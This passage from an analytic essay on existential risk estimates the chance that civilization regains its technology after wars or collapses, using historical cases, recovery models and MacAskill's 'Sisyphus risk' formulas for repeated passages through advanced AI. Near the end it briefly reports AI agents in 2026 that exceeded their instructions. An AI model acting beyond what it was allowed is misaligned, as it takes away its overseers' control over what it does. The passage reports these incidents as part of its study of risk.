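The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed a far larger share of people than either world war, but it left fields, tools and buildings intact. Rodriguez cites estimates that 23 to 60% of Europeans died and that survivors had up to twice as many resources each, though these come from a rough draft that she later published with a warning that parts were probably wrong. In England, where perhaps half the population died, labourers were scarce and could demand more. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, with limited success, and a century after the plague a labourer's wage bought roughly twice as much as before. The population didn't return to its old level until the seventeenth century.

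So technology and living standards can survive a disaster from which the population takes more than two hundred years to recover. But mass death may not raise wages everywhere. In Egypt, the plague left too few people to maintain the irrigation canals, harvests suffered, and labourers seem to have become poorer. The English village needed a plough and a mill, but Egyptian farming needed thousands of people to keep one shared system working, and modern industry is much more like Egyptian farming in this respect.

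Case A kills 1% of humanity, which wouldn't cause a general shortage of workers. How long recovery takes may matter more. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder if it takes longer than a human lifetime, because nobody who ran the old systems is left to explain them. The recoveries after 1945 took five to twenty years, and many of the engineers who had seen the factories stop were still there to restart them.

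### When whole political orders fell

Around 1200 BCE, several states of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. Fire destroyed most of the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, the Hittites abandoned their capital in what is now Turkey, and the trading city of Ugarit in Syria burned and never recovered. Historians still argue about what mixture of drought, invasion, revolt and earthquakes caused these collapses. In Greece, palace clerks were almost the only people who could write, so when the palaces fell, writing disappeared for about four hundred years.

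The losses were much smaller nearby. Egypt grew weaker but survived, as did Assyria and Babylonia, where scribes went on writing. Small kingdoms in Syria preserved parts of Hittite culture. When the Greeks began to write again, in the eighth century BCE, they didn't have to reinvent writing because they could adapt the alphabet of the Phoenicians, traders from the coast of modern Lebanon whose cities had come through the crisis fairly well.

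The western Roman Empire broke up during the fifth century CE. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to tens of thousands, and no European city reached a million again until London did around 1800. Britain's losses were particularly severe. Within a few decades of the end of Roman rule around 410, coins fell out of everyday use, large potteries closed, and in most of the country even the potter's wheel disappeared for two centuries or more.

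Potter's wheels are fairly easy to build and understand, and potters in Gaul were still using them. But a specialised potter needs customers with something to trade and roads safe enough to reach them. Once those had gone, families made their own cruder pots. People can therefore lose a technology they still know about if the market for it disappears. This is a serious concern for advanced chips, which are affordable only because their makers spread enormous costs over buyers worldwide.

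As in the Bronze Age collapse, much survived elsewhere. The eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted until 1453 and preserved Roman law and Greek learning. Monks in the West copied Latin books, and scholars in the Islamic world translated Greek science and added to it. Some of that knowledge took six or seven centuries to return to western Europe, so an intact neighbour doesn't guarantee a quick recovery.

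### Did collapse set people free?

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that collapse often benefited the people at the bottom of society. He uses the term "Goliath" for a society in which a few people control the labour and resources of the rest, ultimately by force. He argues that such societies tend to become more unequal and that inequality makes them fragile. When they fell, the people at the bottom often escaped taxes and forced labour, and most could go on farming. One piece of evidence is that skeletons from parts of western Europe suggest people grew taller after Rome fell, which usually means that they ate better or were ill less often.

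Historians dispute how much such evidence proves. Migrants from the north may have been taller to begin with, and graveyards rarely contain a fair sample of a population. Depopulation also left more land, milk and meat for each survivor, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from freedom. Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that ordinary people lost many comforts, including good pottery and tiled roofs, and that even cattle became smaller than before the Romans came. Other historians doubt that "fall" is the right word and describe a gradual transformation in which local life often continued under new rulers.

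The two views are partly compatible, because a farmer could be free of taxes and better fed while living under a leaking roof. But skeletons from a century later can't show how many people died during the collapse, or whether those people would have thought it worthwhile.

Kemp doesn't think a modern collapse would be liberating. People who grew their own food could do without an empire, but most people now depend on distant farms, power stations and factories. Rulers fighting to keep power might now use nuclear weapons instead of swords. Because states today are so closely connected, a collapse could spread to all of them. Someone who prefers chaos to dictatorship can cite Kemp to argue that collapse has sometimes ended oppression, but not to argue for risking one now.

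### How the gaps in the record bias the estimate

Past recoveries had outside help, so they make unaided recovery look easier than it would be. After 1945 the United States, the world's largest economy, was undamaged and willing, for its own reasons, to help its former enemies. In Case A some countries would still be undamaged, so this bias is modest if the war stays regional. It is large if the war is between the United States and China, because the two countries best able to help others would both be damaged.

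Working trade has the same effect. Economies that could import coal, food and machines could resume production without first making everything they needed. None of the collapses described here was global, and in each, people outside the damaged region still had the technology, so the record doesn't show what happens when every region fails together. This gap matters less for Case A than for the other two cases, but it means the record can't support an r of practically 100% if the war spread through shared software or finance.

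The evidence about past collapses is biased in both directions. Societies that vanished left fewer documents, so we know most about places where somebody survived to write the history, and this makes recovery look more common than it was. But a collapse can also look deeper than it was for most people, because archaeologists find burnt palaces more easily than villages where life continued, and literate people in cities tended to describe the loss of their own world as the end of everything. I expect the first bias to be stronger for small, isolated societies and the second for large empires, but nobody has measured either.

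The recoveries also began after the fighting stopped. Japan and Germany surrendered, and nobody bombed their new factories. If AI-run weapons or computer attacks continued at a low level for decades, investors might never rebuild what an enemy could destroy again. Nuclear weapons add fallout and the possibility of a second, worse war. AI could speed up or hinder reconstruction, since the same systems might help engineers redesign a ruined power grid or leave a country helpless when they failed.

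### A range of r for Case A

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record of successes into a probability. It estimates the chance of another success as

(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Suppose we count ten damaged economies after 1945 and treat all ten as having recovered. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one recovers. But if all ten recovered because America was intact and trade resumed, they are closer to a single trial, for which the rule gives only 2/3.

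Civilization can regain its technology even if a particular country never does, so neither figure is r. In Case A, most of the world keeps its factories and universities. If five industrial regions each had an independent 2/3 chance of restoring today's technology, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1/3)^5, or 99.6%. The regions wouldn't be independent, since they rely on the same chips, fuel and finance, and another war could strike them all. A 5% chance of a shared failure that stopped every region would reduce the chance of at least one success to about 95%.

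These judgments lead to the following range.

| r for Case A | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 70% | 92% | 99% |
| Within 100 years | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |

The hundred-year values go into the chain. The 25-year values are lower mainly because a war could destroy the few places that make advanced chips, and replacing them could take longer than rebuilding bridges and houses. Over a century, the main danger is a second war that turns Case A into something like Case B before the rebuilding is finished. In the low estimate, such a failure has a 10% chance. That is far more pessimistic than anything in the record after 1945, but the great powers never fought each other directly again in that period.

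## Would survivors rebuild after industry is lost?

After Case A, the damaged countries could buy machines and hire engineers from countries that stayed out of the war, much as bombed cities drew on the undamaged parts of their own country. Cases B and C leave few or no countries able to help. Case B destroys much of the industrial world and leaves about 3.3 billion people short of food. Case C spares the factories but leaves only about 83 million people, who are scattered and few of whom can run the machines that remain. Germany has roughly the same population and doesn't make everything it needs even in peacetime.

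The most detailed attempt to estimate r for such cases is Rodriguez's second study, from 2019 and 2020. She considered whether survivors might stay at a low level of technology until a natural disaster killed them. To be cautious, she assumed that recovery takes longer than a lifetime, that everyone who ran the old systems dies, and that their descendants lose farming as well as industry. This is a worse start than in either case.

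### How long a second industrial revolution might take

Farming began independently in several parts of the world within about 5,000 years, after the last ice age ended and the climate became stable. Rodriguez infers that people discover farming fairly easily when the climate allows it, and she expects survivors to farm again within years. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. That single case doesn't show whether industry needs a rare combination of conditions, because ships were already carrying goods and ideas around the world, and other countries copied Britain before they could have had industrial revolutions of their own.

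Some historians think that Rome and China came close to industrializing. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had blast furnaces, printing, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery, and its harvests grew faster than its population. Others think Britain could industrialize only because it had cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention, all at once. Rodriguez adopted this second view, which is less hopeful about rebuilding.

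She described the wait for industry with an exponential distribution, in which an industrial revolution is equally likely in every year, however long people have already waited. If the average wait is m years, the chance that it ends within t years is

1 − exp(−t/m)

Her best guess for m, the average wait, was 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. This gives a 5% chance of regaining industry within 500 years, 63% within 10,000 and 95% within 30,000. For a pessimistic guess, she supposed that Britain had been very lucky, and that only one history in ten would have produced industry as early as ours did. That raises the average wait to about 90,000 years.

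Survivors would know and own things that the first farmers didn't, so she divided these waits by her guesses of how much faster they would progress.

| What would differ from the first time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge and books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, helped by hygiene and simple medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
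| Surviving institutions and values, such as the scientific method | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low ends of these factors gives a speed-up of about 3 times, and multiplying the high ends gives 90 times. The average wait for recovery is then 100 to 3,700 years on the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one, though an unlucky world could wait several times longer. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez called that estimate very speculative. Without that factor, the best guess becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

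Several readers of the study thought her estimates of the wait were far too long. One expected survivors to reach the level of ancient Athens within a century and modern industry within another, reasoning that the first inventors lost most of their time finding out what was possible. This is a good point, because knowing that aeroplanes work shows people which experiments are worth trying, even if it doesn't give them an engine factory. Another reader suggested comparing survivors with poor countries that have caught up quickly with rich ones. That comparison is weaker, because those countries could buy machines from places that already made them.

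Rodriguez's calculation also stops at a second industrial revolution, while r requires roughly today's technology. The first time, that took about another 250 years.

### From a waiting time to a chance of recovery

Rodriguez put the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99%. She assumed that industry would eventually return unless a natural disaster killed everyone first. She based the rate of such disasters on a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They had concluded from the long survival of our genus, *Homo*, that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

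Her figures fit a race between two random events. If extinction takes 870,000 years on average and recovery takes m years, the chance that recovery comes first is

870,000 ÷ (870,000 + m)

The result is 97% with an average wait of 30,000 years, close to the top of her pessimistic range, and 99.99% with an average wait of about 110 years.

These high percentages depend heavily on the assumed extinction rate. When Rodriguez used a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the lowest chance of recovery fell from 97% to 32%. That rate is an upper limit based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone, and the true natural rate is almost certainly lower, so 32% is probably too low. But both rates cover only natural disasters.

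If leftover nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens added a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), and recovery took an average of 3,300 years, the chance of recovery would fall from 99.6% to 75%. Anyone who expects a war among AI powers to leave such weapons behind can't use the 97% figure without adjusting it for that risk.

The formula also leaves out every way survivors could fail to recover except extinction. If something made industry permanently impossible, they might farm for hundreds of thousands of years without recovering. When Rodriguez published the study, more than two years after she stopped working on it, she warned that it was outdated and that she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely, though she didn't give a new number. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

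### Who else expects recovery

William MacAskill is about as optimistic, putting the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%, even if only 8 million people survive, a tenth of the number in Case C. His estimate would drop below 90% if people had already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels, according to a note to his book *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025).

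MacAskill's agreement with Rodriguez is weaker evidence than it looks, because they worked closely together. He advised her on the wider project. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilization from scratch, supervised her study. She also drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, another existential risk researcher, and both she and Dartnell contributed to MacAskill's book. All four may be right, but their estimates aren't independent.

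Opinion is much more divided outside this group. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, the philosopher Toby Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. He stresses how little information anyone has, but finds the 10% estimate hard to believe because civilization arose independently more than five times. His interviewer replied that there had been only one industrial revolution. Ord's argument is therefore strong evidence that survivors would rebuild towns and farms, but weaker evidence that they would rebuild industry.

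### Coal, metal and climate

According to figures Rodriguez cites, the average American uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average European 40,000. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, somewhat more than one European uses. Windmills and waterwheels could power lights, radios and small workshops for survivors long before they could support a modern city.

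Steel, bricks and cement also need great heat, which today comes mostly from fossil fuels. People have already mined much of the easiest coal, but Rodriguez says plenty remains near the surface. In 2018, one open mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain did in 1850. This argument is convincing for survivors who live near such a mine or can repair a railway to it, but it weakens every year as mining continues. Dartnell agrees that there is plenty of coal, but he told 80,000 Hours that survivors would probably struggle to get much oil.

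Charcoal could replace some of the coal, and Brazilian companies already use it to make steel. Dartnell expects forests to grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two. But as the population recovered, people would want that land for food. People in Elizabethan England did too, and the loss of nearby forests made wood expensive and pushed them towards coal. Charcoal therefore suits Case C better than Case B, in which 3.3 billion people need most of the farmland from the start.

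One reader of Rodriguez's study worried that expensive resources could prevent industry altogether. If output grew no faster than the population, people would stay poor and have nothing to invest. The best protection against this is productive farming. Dartnell writes that survivors who understood crop rotation, made fertilizer from manure and bones, and built simple machines could farm as productively as Britain did just before it industrialized. One farm worker could then feed five other people, who would be free to mine, build and teach.

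Ores are depleted too, but ruined cities contain huge amounts of refined metal. Survivors could melt down scrap long before they could run a blast furnace. Arepo doubts that this would help for long. Much of the metal might corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years, and each round of recycling wastes some of it. If people recycled everything once a decade and lost 5% each time, half would be gone after about 130 years. Collecting scrap across hundreds of miles is also harder than digging ore from one mine.

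These corrosion and recycling figures are rough, as Arepo says, and iron and aluminium are too common in the Earth's crust to exhaust. Still, survivors would have most of our scrap if they rebuilt within two centuries but little of it if they took two thousand years, so a slow recovery could become even slower.

Nuclear winter would end within a decade or so, but survivors could also face lasting climate change, mostly from greenhouse gases that people had released before the war. The writer Mark Lynas told 80,000 Hours that even after six degrees of warming, people could grow crops in places such as Alaska or the Antarctic Peninsula. Those crops would keep some people alive, but they might not feed enough miners and engineers to rebuild industry. But warming that severe would require people to burn far more fossil fuel than they have so far, and a collapse would stop most emissions. An unstable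 climate might be worse than a warm one, since farming began only after the climate stabilized.

A war with engineered organisms could also damage farming directly. David Denkenberger, who researches resilient foods, pointed out that wheat, rice and maize are all grasses. If a crop disease destroyed the grass family, survivors would lose the plants that supported nearly every early civilization. The main exception was in the Andes, where people relied on potatoes. Denkenberger was still fairly optimistic about recovery, though he called it "not a sure thing".

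### Keeping practical knowledge

People can forget a skill while its products are still standing. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete after Rome fell and didn't regain it until 1824, even though anyone could examine the Pantheon. Rodriguez explains that small populations are most at risk because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a village has too few pupils for one to surpass the teacher and make up for the others.

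Survivors would have manuals, a great advantage over the people who admired the Pantheon but had no instructions for building one. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, including some 900,000 in countries without nuclear weapons. Most paper rots in damp buildings, but about 80,000 libraries are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Rodriguez thinks survivors could learn basic medicine, crop rotation and much of science from these books.

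Surviving machines would help as well. The first inventors needed 200 to 300 years to make a precise metal screw thread, but a survivor could find one in almost any workshop and use it to cut more. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators out of car alternators. In the 1980s, a machinist made an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, but he already knew how to work metal. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) illustrates the problem with someone who knows what a bicycle is but not how to ride it. A few thousand teams of specialists have the know-how for making advanced chips, and in Case C nearly all of those people would be dead.

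A language model could help with some of this. Many models run on an ordinary laptop without the internet, and a solar panel can power the laptop. Survivors could describe the tools they had and ask how to make a pump from them, which is quicker than searching a library. But models can give wrong answers confidently, which hampered beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues even though those beginners could check the internet. Survivors would need to check a model's advice against printed manuals, especially on medicine and chemicals.

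The surviving computers would wear out before anyone could make new chips. Solar panels last for decades, but a laptop in regular use typically works for five to ten years, and its battery often fails sooner. Solid-state drives can lose their data after a few years without power. A group that stored several computers in a dry place, powered the drives regularly and swapped parts could perhaps keep a model running for twenty or thirty years. Case C's survivors would inherit far more computers than they could use, which might add another decade or two, but those would eventually fail with age as well.

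An AI model could help the first generation learn trades and write down what they had learned, but it couldn't preserve knowledge for their great-grandchildren. Materials that last much longer already exist. A commenter on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* mentions the Rosetta Project, Memory of Mankind and the Arctic World Archive, which aim to preserve information on durable media. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault holds more than a million seed samples. Blanco and colleagues warn that such stores are useful only if people know about them and can understand what they find, which may be in a language they no longer speak.

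Case C's population would at least grow back. At 1% growth a year, which 80,000 Hours gives as a typical rate for farming societies, 83 million people would become 8.3 billion in about 460 years. Specialised trades could return well before then, since Britain had only about 10 million people when its industrial revolution was under way.

### If every attempt leaves less for the next

Survivors might rebuild and then suffer another collapse. Rodriguez thought there were probably enough resources to recover once or even a few times, but was less sure about many times. Arepo illustrates this worry with a parable about a civilization that lives on apples from a very tall tree. Its people pick the lowest fruit first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose their ladders, the next civilization has to start again with only the high fruit left.

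Arepo's model concerns the time of perils, the period in which a civilization can destroy itself and hasn't yet made itself safe. The chance of getting through it is

(1 − yearly risk of collapse)^(years of danger)

Scarcer resources slow progress after a collapse, so each collapse multiplies the years of danger by a factor Arepo calls friction. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.1% and the dangerous period lasts 120 years, and we have already lived through 80 of them. Our chance of getting through the rest is 96%. The next civilization's chance is 84% if friction is 1.4, 62% if it is 4, and 15% if it is 16.

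Part of that drop is unrelated to resources, because the next civilization would have to live through all 120 years and we have only 40 left. Even without friction, its chance would be 89%. The rest of the drop depends entirely on friction, which Arepo admits nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. Success in this model also requires spreading to other stars, so most of the argument concerns what happens after recovery. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that the parable fits the difficulty of recovering better than the difficulty of what comes later, and Arepo conceded the point.

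Friction lengthens the wait for industry to return. Rodriguez's least favourable guess about resources is that scarcity would halve the speed of progress, which amounts to a friction of 2. In the earlier example, with a 3,300-year wait and a 1 in 10,000 yearly danger, a further friction of 4 would reduce the chance of recovery from 75% to about 43%. If natural disasters were the only danger, the chance would stay above 98% even with that friction. Scarcity alone is therefore unlikely to prevent recovery, but it could greatly lengthen the period in which survivors might destroy themselves.

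### A simulation of repeated collapse

Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, mainly to learn how often astronomers might detect a civilization like ours. They ran each future 200 times with slightly different numbers. Every year, a society gains a fixed amount of technology and uses up some of its resources. It collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology and lies dormant for several decades before regaining a fraction of its original resources and growing again.

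Two of the futures resemble dictatorship and disorder. "Big Brother is Watching" is a centralized authoritarian society, and "Wild West" is a deregulated, competitive and fragmented one. Both are short of resources.

| Setting | Big Brother | Wild West |
|---|---|---|
| Resources at the start | 400 | 700 |
| Resources used each year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Yearly chance of a random disaster | 0.3% | 0.1% |
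| Technology left after a collapse | 60% | 30% |
| Years of dormancy | 40 | 70 |
| Share of resources regained | 15% | 10% |

Both societies collapsed in every run. Big Brother collapsed nearly ten times on average, the first time within about 200 years. A rough calculation from the settings suggests that Wild West first collapses after about 370 years and collapses around six times in total. It also suggests that both societies are active for about 60% of the millennium, because Big Brother collapses more often but lies dormant for less time after each one.

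The simulation can't show which kind of government recovers better, because Blanco and colleagues assumed that a central ruler preserves more technology and rebuilds faster than fragmented rule does. They state that the values are "not based on empirical observation". The number of collapses under dictatorship and its shorter dormancy are therefore not evidence for or against it. The two societies also differ in their resources and in how often disasters strike, and "Wild West" is still a hierarchy ruled by a few people, which is not the same as a world of many AI powers.

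The simulation also cannot supply a value of r, because every society becomes active again after its dormancy. A society counts as active if it has any resources left, however primitive it is. Working through the settings suggests that in a typical run both societies end the millennium with less than a quarter of the technology they started with, so neither would have recovered by the definition used here.

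The simulation is more useful for showing which settings matter. Blanco and colleagues varied one setting at a time in the seven futures that always collapsed. The share of resources regained and the speed of using them up usually had the largest effects, and near certain thresholds a small change kept a society active for much more of the time. Random disasters mattered most in one future, where they had a 0.5% chance of striking each year. The length of dormancy had a more gradual effect. The share of technology that survived a collapse made almost no difference, but only because technology in this model doesn't help a society find resources or avoid disasters. Real survivors with better technology could mine deeper coal or build better windmills.

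The model also differs from Arepo's in that a society regains the same share of its *original* resources after every collapse, so the tenth attempt has as much to work with as the second. If each attempt left less for the next, the later cycles would be shorter than in the simulation.

### Ranges of r for Cases B and C

These estimates account for the chance that humanity dies out before it rebuilds industry, and the chance that something permanently prevents industry from returning, such as a ruined climate or the loss of the main crops. The inputs are judgments. "Eventually" means at any time before humanity dies out.

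| r | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, within 200 years | 15% | 60% | 90% |
| Case B, eventually | 80% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Case C, within 200 years | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Case C, eventually | 45% | 85% | 99% |

The chain uses the values for eventual recovery. For Case B, the middle estimate assumes an average wait of 200 years, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of extinction from man-made causes, and a 3% chance of a permanent barrier. The wait is short because billions of people survive, many already know how to farm, and some industry may remain in the Southern Hemisphere. The low estimate assumes an average wait of 1,000 years and a 10% chance of a permanent barrier.

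For Case C, the middle estimate assumes an average wait of 1,000 years, the same yearly danger and a 5% chance of a permanent barrier. It is lower than MacAskill's figure mainly because a war with engineered pathogens could leave dangers that natural extinction rates don't include. The low estimate assumes a wait of 10,000 years, about as long as it took the first time. The high estimate is largely based on the optimists' view that books, scrap and knowing what is possible would speed everything up, and it assumes no man-made danger remains.

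The estimate for Case C depends more on the yearly danger than on any plausible assumption about coal or libraries. If that danger were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the middle estimate would fall from 85% to about 47%.

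## Would people survive advanced AI the second time?

People who regain today's technology will be able to build advanced AI, which will be dangerous for them too. The next factor in the chain, x, is the chance that building it ends in an existential catastrophe. Much of the danger concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, including the power to make destructive technologies more easily. If he is right, x would stay above zero even in a society that had solved alignment, because someone could order an obedient system to design a plague. A dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever counts under c instead, to avoid counting the same loss twice.

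### MacAskill's model of a second passage

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the main argument about a second attempt in *Rerunning the Time of Perils* (2025). Suppose people build superintelligence and survive, but a war or plague later returns civilization to the technology of at least 100 years earlier, an event he calls a "catastrophic setback". Their descendants would have to rebuild industry, develop advanced AI and solve alignment again. MacAskill calls the extra danger from this repetition "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever.

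The simplest version allows one setback. Let p be the chance that a passage through the time of perils ends in existential catastrophe, and q the chance of a catastrophic setback after people have survived a passage. The first passage fails with probability p. For the second to fail, people must survive the first (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and then fail (p again). The total risk is

p + (1 − p)qp

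MacAskill takes p from Toby Ord, who puts existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, or 17%. He sets q at 10%, purely as an illustration. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the total rises from 17% to 18.4%.

The addition is small because the setback is unlikely. People who have already suffered one face the full 17%, and x describes their situation. The formula also assumes that they rebuild. With the middle values of e and r for Case C, humanity would have only about an 81% chance of reaching a second passage. A 17% risk in that passage would bring the overall chance of failure after the setback to 33%.

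Sisyphus risk matters most for disasters that rarely kill everyone. Ord gives nuclear war about a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. If there were also a 5% chance that nuclear war set civilization back after superintelligence, and the second transition to advanced AI carried a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, that would add 0.5 percentage points. The total would be 0.6%, six times the direct figure.

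MacAskill's essay is a draft, written in about a day with heavy use of AI and posted for comments. He argues that a world with aligned superintelligence could still collapse, because several rival governments might control such systems for decades, and AI could make biological weapons cheaper before anyone had built good defences. He also describes a slower collapse, in which fear leads to a ban on advanced AI and birth rates keep falling until, by 2400, the few hundred million people left can no longer make computer chips. One commenter doubted this, because groups that kept having children would replace those that didn't. Another thought 10% was too high for plagues, since robots don't catch diseases or need farms, and a few systems could preserve expertise in nearly every field. That is a good objection if the robots can already maintain themselves when the plague arrives.

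### Repeated setbacks

A civilization that has collapsed once could collapse again. Let E be the chance of eventual existential catastrophe, starting from a fresh passage. The passage fails with probability p. With probability (1 − p)q people survive it but suffer a setback, which returns them to the start and to the same risk E. Otherwise they are safe for good. So

E = p + (1 − p)qE

and solving for E gives

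E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The average number of passages is 1 / (1 − (1 − p)q). With p at 17%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of a setback after each passage (q) | Average number of passages | Eventual catastrophe (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 29% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 67% |

Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, reached a similar conclusion without the formula. An endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding would need something that always brought civilization down, never killed everyone, and could not be overcome by any later civilization. He expected any such cycle to end eventually, in extinction or in a civilization that lasts. The formula also implies that the cycle ends, because the chance of n setbacks in a row, ((1 − p)q)ⁿ, shrinks as n grows. Even with q at 50%, the chance of five in a row is only about 1%.

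MacAskill also asks whether it is better to reduce p or q. A small reduction in p lowers E in proportion to 1 − q, and an equally small reduction in q lowers it in proportion to p(1 − p). Reducing q therefore matters more only when

p(1 − p) > 1 − q

With p at 17% and q at MacAskill's illustrative 10%, taking one percentage point off p helps about six times as much as taking one off q, because p applies to every passage and q only creates extra passages. Taking a point off q would help more only if q exceeded about 86%. With p at 50%, q would have to exceed 75%.

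That comparison assumes that both risks are equally hard to reduce by one percentage point. A commenter suggested that it might be more natural to compare proportional reductions, such as cutting either risk by a tenth. By that measure, a small reduction in q matters more once q exceeds about 55%. This is still far above 10%, but someone who expected repeated wars among AI powers might believe q is that high.

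Both formulas also assume that every passage is equally dangerous. Arepo's *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* includes one model with constant odds and another in which the odds change after each collapse. They might worsen as resources run out, or improve for a while if rebuilt societies are more cautious. MacAskill allows the danger to vary by giving the second passage its own risk, p₂, so the added term becomes (1 − p₁)qp₂. He expects a later society to do worse because he thinks today's is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. In his example, a 5% risk the first time, a 20% risk the second and a 10% chance of a setback produce about 2 percentage points of Sisyphus risk, two-fifths as much as the original danger. But nobody has observed another society developing AI, so he can compare ours only with imagined ones.

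### A war before AI is safe and a war after

MacAskill's model is about setbacks that come after people have made advanced AI safe. A preventive strike on a rival's AI project would come earlier, before anyone had done that. This comparison is an inference from his model, and he doesn't make it himself.

| When the war comes | AI risk ahead without the war | AI risk ahead for survivors who rebuild |
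|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has made advanced AI safe | p₁ | p₂ |
| After people have made it safe | About zero | p₂ |

If a war comes after people have survived the transition to advanced AI, rebuilding means going through it again. An earlier war postpones the first transition or replaces it with another. If both transitions carry a 17% risk, the late war raises the remaining AI risk from about zero to 17%, and the early war leaves it at 17%. The early war still kills people and may prevent recovery, but it increases the AI risk only if the later attempt is riskier than the one it interrupted.

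So x is p₂ in either case, but how much harm the war does depends on its timing. Adding Sisyphus risk to the harm of a war in the middle of an AI race counts a danger from advanced AI that people would have had to face anyway.

One commenter thought that a setback of only ten years, well short of the 100-year threshold, could force people to repeat much of the time of perils, and that such setbacks were more likely than longer ones. Another agreed that the threshold "isn't quite what we want" and suggested asking instead whether civilization falls back from having aligned superintelligence to having none. By this test, a ten-year setback could matter a great deal if it came just after the first safe system and destroyed every copy, while a war that set progress back 100 years might not matter if people had made AI safe two centuries earlier.

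This correction makes Case A relevant, since an attack on a few chip factories could set computing back by a decade. Even a delay that destroys no AI system could be harmful, because it lengthens the dangerous period. Arepo gives a toy example in which the yearly risk of a major collapse is 0.2%. An economic depression that delays progress by ten years would then add about 2 percentage points to the chance of collapse before people reach safety. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces the expected value of the future by about 0.4%.

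### Is surviving once a sign that AI is easy to survive?

The most important objection to MacAskill's model came from a commenter who distinguished chance from ignorance. A fair coin that lands heads once may still land tails on the next toss. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, then after one toss lands heads, we know every later toss will too.

Alignment might be like the second coin. If it is easy, anyone who builds advanced AI will probably manage it, and if it is hard, almost everyone will fail. A 17% risk could then mean that we are 17% confident that alignment is hard. People who survived advanced AI the first time would know that alignment is easy, and building it again would add no risk.

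Most beliefs about AI probably mix the two. Suppose we are 80% confident that each passage carries a 1% risk and 20% confident that each carries an 81% risk. The average is 17%. People are much more likely to survive if the risk is low, so after one success the chance that they live in the dangerous world falls from 20% to 4.6%. Their estimate for the next passage falls to 4.7%. In general,

p₂ = p − V / (1 − p)

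where V is the variance of the estimates, a measure of how far apart they lie. If the danger is pure chance, V is zero and the second passage looks as dangerous as the first. In the mixed example, the Sisyphus risk for a 10% chance of a setback is about 0.4 points instead of 1.4.

MacAskill accepted that the rerun would be less risky than his model implied. But he replied that worlds where AI will almost certainly go well or badly, whatever anyone does, aren't the relevant ones for deciding how to act. A forum post on different senses of alignment by default calls the worlds where choices matter most "affectable". MacAskill argued that if we discount future reruns because alignment may be easy, we should also discount work on alignment today. He added that uncertainty about engineered plagues seems to come more from chance than from ignorance, so they become relatively more important.

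This reply is reasonable about priorities, but it doesn't answer the objection as a point about probability. An estimate of x has to cover what would happen to the survivors in all cases, including those where nobody's efforts make a difference. Another commenter made the related point that if AI is very likely to go well, other catastrophes become the main threat to a good future.

The objection applies only to a late war. If war interrupts the first transition to advanced AI, nobody will have learned whether alignment is easy. Even after a late war, someone might doubt the evidence from the first transition, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the view that this distorts estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. If he is right, survivors can treat having come through the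 first transition as evidence about how hard alignment is.

Nobody yet knows how hard it is to make advanced AI act on human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one reason for optimism. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and seem to absorb human values from it, whereas earlier researchers had worried about how to teach a machine those values at all. But a model can understand what people value without acting on it, and the AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 came from models trained in roughly this way. The case for optimism would also apply to a rebuilt society only if it trained its AI similarly, which would require an enormous amount of digital text.

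### How much alignment knowledge would survive?

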